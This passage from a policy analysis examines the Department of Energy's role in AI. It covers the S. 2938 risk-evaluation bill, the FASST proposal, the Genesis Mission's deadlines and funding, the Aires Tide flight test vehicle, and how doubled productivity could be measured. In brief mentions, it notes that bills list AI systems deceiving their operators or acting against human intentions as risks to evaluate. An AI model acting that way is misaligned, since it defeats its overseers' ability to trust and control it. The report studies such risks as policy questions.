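Hawley and Blumenthal argue publicly for federal evaluation in general. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Blumenthal says companies have rushed unsafe products to market and that a federal body should be "on the lookout". Neither senator explains in the article why that body should be the Department of Energy.

Wendin Smith cited the NNSA's expertise as a reason, and Anthropic cited the sensitivity of weapons information. NIST expected TRAINS members to contribute "technical infrastructure" as well as experts, and few agencies have secure computers that match the laboratories'.

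These advantages are strongest for weapons and weaker for the other risks that S. 2938 would have the Department examine. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes AI systems that deceive their operators. It also includes serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, subjects on which a weapons laboratory has no special knowledge. A Senate Commerce Committee aide made a similar distinction in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), suggesting national security experts for nuclear and biological tests and perhaps outside testers for deception.

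The aide was describing a plan from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who wants NIST's experts to set enforceable standards in coordination with other agencies. Much of Congress is moving in the same direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three leading frontier AI bills in December 2026 would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It rates the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, as the strongest. That bill would place government evaluators inside companies, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

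Making the Department an AI regulator would also recreate a combination of roles that Congress broke up in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and critics complained that it put promotion first. Congress abolished the commission and gave the licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The old commission's research and weapons work later passed to the Department of Energy. As an AI regulator, the Department would be judging OpenAI, Google and xAI while working with them on the Genesis Mission.

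In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes a related objection to the NSA's role. Under the June order, the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. Liu would add assessors from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose contracts restrict outside work and so keep them from depending on developers' money. Nearly all the Department's laboratories belong to the same legal category, but some now share computers and research projects with AI companies and their chip suppliers, so they would offer less of the independence Liu wants.

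Commerce has this conflict too, since it exists partly to help American companies sell their products, and CAISI's official role is to be the AI industry's main contact in government. CAISI's advantage is its breadth, as it already has agreements with five major developers and can call on specialists from other agencies. It would probably be most sensible to give Commerce or a new regulator the power to demand a model and block its release, and have the NNSA do the nuclear tests that nobody else can do. The law would need to guarantee that the NNSA receives the models, because that currently depends on each company's consent.

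## How did the FASST proposal give way to the Genesis Mission, and what has it produced?

The Department's plan to put AI at the centre of its research began under President Biden as FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology). Congress never funded it as proposed. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and it revives most of the plan with much less new public money. The mission's best-known result so far is a 3D-printed test vehicle for the nuclear weapons programme.

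### The FASST proposal

The Department presented FASST in May 2024 and published a roadmap that July. Under the plan, the laboratories would turn their experimental records into training data, build energy-efficient AI supercomputers, use them to train scientific models, and apply the models to problems such as batteries, power grids and fusion. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the aim as "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems".

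Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to pay for it six days earlier. Their *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) contained the same four parts and gave the Department three years to develop leading models for open science and national security. It also called for at least eight AI research centres at the national laboratories and at least 500 new researchers. It authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, compared with a 2024 budget of $8.24 billion for the Office of Science, which pays for most of the Department's basic research.

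The bill included a programme on the risks of AI itself. The Department would have studied whether models could reveal classified information, help with nuclear weapons, deceive their operators or act against human intentions. Unlike the later Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it gave the Department no power to make companies take part.

Congress neither passed the bill nor made the separate appropriation needed to fund it. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office. According to the DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*, the office's budget stayed at $8.24 billion that year, which left little room for a programme of that size. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concludes that FASST never got past planning. It also notes that AI research at the laboratories has had support from both parties, so the election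 and the short time left probably hurt FASST more than any opposition to the idea.

Some of the FASST work survived under Genesis. Zhang (2025) found in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that some of the first Genesis awards came from competitions the Department had opened in 2024. The budget law of July 2025 also provided $150 million for scientific AI models, mainly to clean and prepare data, and $115 million for AI at the NNSA. The Genesis order has rules on cybersecurity and on vetting users, but the risk programme did not survive, and the order does not tell the Department to study the dangers of AI models.

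### The order and its deadlines

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It puts the energy secretary in charge of the work inside the Department and has the president's science adviser coordinate the other agencies. Darío Gil, the Department's under secretary for science and a former head of IBM Research, runs the mission day to day.

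The order does not contain the mission's best-known goal, which is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That comes from a Department press release. The order instead sets a series of short deadlines, counted from 24 November 2025:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
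| 90 days (22 February) | Identify available computers, including those of companies |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add outside data securely |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
| 270 days (21 August) | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on one challenge, if funds allow |
| One year (24 November) | Report to the president on results |

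The Department published 26 challenges on 12 February, ranging from building fusion plants to digitising eighty years of nuclear records. IFP found that most grew out of projects the laboratories already had, and that the Department's call for research proposals listed 21 priorities that only partly matched the challenges. IFP urged the Department to choose fewer challenges, saying "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". But in July Gil announced an increase to 33, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*.

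### How the platform is meant to work

The order's central project is the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the Department's data, models, computers and laboratory equipment. In a search for a new material, for example, scientists would first gather the records of earlier experiments, convert them to a common format and note how each measurement was made. They would then use a supercomputer to train a model that predicts a material's properties from its composition. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, would propose new compositions and simulate the most promising ones. A robotic laboratory would make and measure a few of them, and the results, including the failures, would be added to the training data for the next round. The Department hopes this will cut the development time of some materials from decades to months.

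In December 2025, the Department gave the Transformational AI Models Consortium $30 million, through Argonne, to build models that serve several sciences and improve themselves as they are used. It also divided $40 million among four laboratories for the American Science Cloud, which is to store and share the data and models. Project teams can also use companies' models and the supercomputers.

Preparing the data may be the hardest part. Gil told a House committee in December 2025 that "the data is the heart of the equation" and that the work would have to be done field by field. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a year later Gil still saw "a huge amount of effort" ahead in preparing datasets. Robotic experiments also suit some fields better than others. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has commissioned automated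 equipment for studying microbes that live without oxygen, but researchers cannot run thousands of quick trials on a fusion reactor.

IFP sees a conflict between building a platform for all scientists and solving the listed challenges. A model for cleaning up nuclear waste mainly needs the records and specialists of Savannah River National Laboratory. A general platform needs common standards across all 17 laboratories, which is slower work and may not help the cleanup much. IFP thinks the Department should decide which comes first.

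### Public money and company credits

The order committed no money. The Department, other agencies and companies have since announced large sums, but these overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

| Announcement | Amount | Provider | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget law, July 2025 | $265 million | Congress | New money for AI at the Department, including the NNSA |
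| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | The Department | Awards largely to national laboratories, partly from the budget law |
| Call for proposals, 2026 | $293 million | The Department | Funding offered for research on the challenges |
| Larger awards, October 2026 | $159 million | The Department | 12 projects |
| Agencies' commitments, July 2026 | Over $5 billion | About 15 federal agencies | Awards, datasets and facilities, from the agencies' budgets |
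| Consortium, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 companies and other partners | AI tools and computing credits |

In July 2026 the Department chose 278 projects from the call. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Selection only started negotiations, and the Department kept the right to withdraw.

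Most of the projects are small. Phase I awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II awards $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*. In October, the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II projects, averaging about $13 million each, and six Phase I projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One of the new projects will simulate the operation of SPARC, a fusion machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is developing. The Department counts 297 projects in the first year, one more than the total from the two announcements.

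The American Institute of Physics reported in July that the Department would spend over $250 million of its own budget on the research awards. If that covered only the July projects, October's awards raised the total above $400 million, well over the $293 million in the funding call.

The $5 billion is a much looser figure. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He said at the same hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The Defense Department promised over $200 million for fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion for a later year whose budget Congress had not yet passed. Much of the $5 billion therefore looks like money that agencies are redirecting or hope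 to receive, rather than an addition to research spending.

By mid-2026 at least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, had signed memorandums of understanding with the Department. In February the Department also set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members contribute computing, models or expertise and gain access to the Department's data and facilities. The consortium had about 40 members in July and about 70 in November. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that NVIDIA pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, together about 70% of the October total of $2.4 billion. Anthropic also contributed, despite the president's order against federal use of its technology.

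The companies' $2.4 billion happens to equal the annual amount the 2024 bill would have authorised for FASST, but it buys less. A credit probably costs a company less to provide than its stated value, and a laboratory cannot use credits to pay a technician or buy a microscope.

### Aires Tide

The NNSA calls Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle, the "first tangible demonstration" of the Genesis platform. It was built to measure the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. The NNSA's three laboratories and its Kansas City plant worked on it together, and in May 2026 they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. NNSA (2026) calls both tests successful and says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing.

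Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the laboratories designed the vehicle using a commercial frontier model and made it with 3D printing. They ran the model on classified computers with no outside connection. The supercomputers Venado and El Capitan supported the design work. Williams describes the project as a proof of concept for developing new nuclear weapons quickly, and says that decisions to use such weapons remain with the president.

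The announcement gives no cost or schedule for Aires Tide and names no earlier vehicle as the basis for the "seven times faster" comparison. If all the work took place between the order and the test flights, it lasted about six months, so a traditional project would take about three and a half years. That is plausible, but the NNSA has not published a start date.

The figures also combine the effects of AI and 3D printing. Printing can save a lot of time on its own, because engineers don't have to order special tools for each part. To find out what AI added, the laboratories would need to compare Aires Tide with a similar vehicle that engineers designed without AI and then printed. They would still learn little about warheads from that comparison, because a warhead has to work reliably after decades in storage, while a test vehicle only has to survive one flight.

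It is also unclear how much the Genesis Mission contributed. Both supercomputers, and the agreement to run an OpenAI model on Venado, predate the order. Aires Tide is good evidence that the weapons laboratories can use AI in a real engineering project, but weak evidence for the claimed savings.

Most other results will take longer. A nine-month project that the Department selected in July 2026 could not finish before spring 2027, even if the money arrived immediately.

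### What would count as doubled productivity?

The Department appears to have published no baseline or formula for its main goal, and the wording of that goal varies. The original press release refers to the productivity and impact of science and engineering, while in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), Kratsios speaks of doubling "the pace of discovery".

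In a December 2025 discussion with a House committee, Gil named several measures of success: AI computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. These would show whether the Department had built the platform and whether people were using it, but not whether science had become more productive. The order's annual report must cover "measurable scientific advances", publications and prototypes, which are closer to measures of productivity, but the order does not explain how to weigh a prototype against a paper or require anyone to publish the report.

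Some individual challenges have clearer targets. For example, the Department wants AI to make power grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to halve the time needed to deliver nuclear plants. Someone could check in a few years whether these targets had been met, but could not combine the results into a single figure for American science.

Faster calculations also don't translate directly into faster research. Gil told the committee that AI models already speed up some work by 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times. Suppose simulations take up 30% of a project and AI makes them 1,000 times faster. The project then takes

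0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.70

of the original time, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast overall. To double its speed, AI would have to eliminate half of all the time the project takes, including the time for building equipment, running experiments and checking results.

Doubling productivity in a decade means growth of about 7% a year. Productivity is output divided by input, so the choice of input matters too. If Congress cut a research budget by 13% and scientists still produced the same results, productivity per dollar would rise by 15%. The Department would need to settle on a measure before budgets change, or it could present budget cuts as progress.

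### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Critics argue that the Department is paying for Genesis by cutting funding for other science. Granted AI reports that in the nuclear physics programme, which has a budget of $866 million, grants fell by 18%, the Department redirected a further 10% to Genesis, and about a third of expiring grants were not renewed. Granted AI sells grant-writing software and is not an ideal source for budget figures, but IFP's independent analysis supports the basic point. It found that most of the money for Genesis comes from the Department's regular budget, including work that the Office of Science was already funding.

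*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds. In April, according to Semafor, he had argued that the administration's proposed cuts would not derail advanced research, because AI makes research more efficient and private capital is filling the gap. Private investors spend heavily on fusion and AI, but they have little reason to pay for particle physics.

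The overall budget partly supports Gil. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the Office of Science by 14%, to $7.1 billion. Congress instead gave the office $8.4 billion, $160 million more than the year before, according to Granted AI. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, found that the office was one of the few in the Department whose budget grew.

But a $160 million increase covers only a little over half of the $293 million call. Unless other parts of the Department paid for the rest, some of the money must have come from existing research budgets. Whether that counts as diversion depends partly on where the money went, but even spending it on AI for nuclear physics could mean that some nuclear physicists lose their grants.

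Genesis did not cause all the losses. The EFI Foundation (2026), an energy policy group, found that the Department cancelled 345 projects in 2025 and made fewer new science and energy awards than in any other recent year. Trump signed the order near the end of that year. The critics are right that Genesis draws on existing funds, but the public figures do not show how much other research it has displaced. The pressure on other research could grow, because the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the Office of Science by 13%, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

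### Congress and the programme's future

Congress has paid for parts of the Genesis Mission but has not passed a law establishing it. A later president could end the mission by revoking the executive order that created it, as Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI.

The White House requested $1.2 billion for 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum at the Department. The office would support Genesis and build more AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, roughly a fifth of what the 2024 bill would have authorised for FASST each year. In early December the Department was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

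Gil told Wilkinson that the mission will take a decade and cannot reach its intended scale without "Congress making it their own". He has been giving members of both parties demonstrations and technical help. IFP also wants more money from Congress, but only once the Department has set out concrete goals, measures of success and a spending plan.
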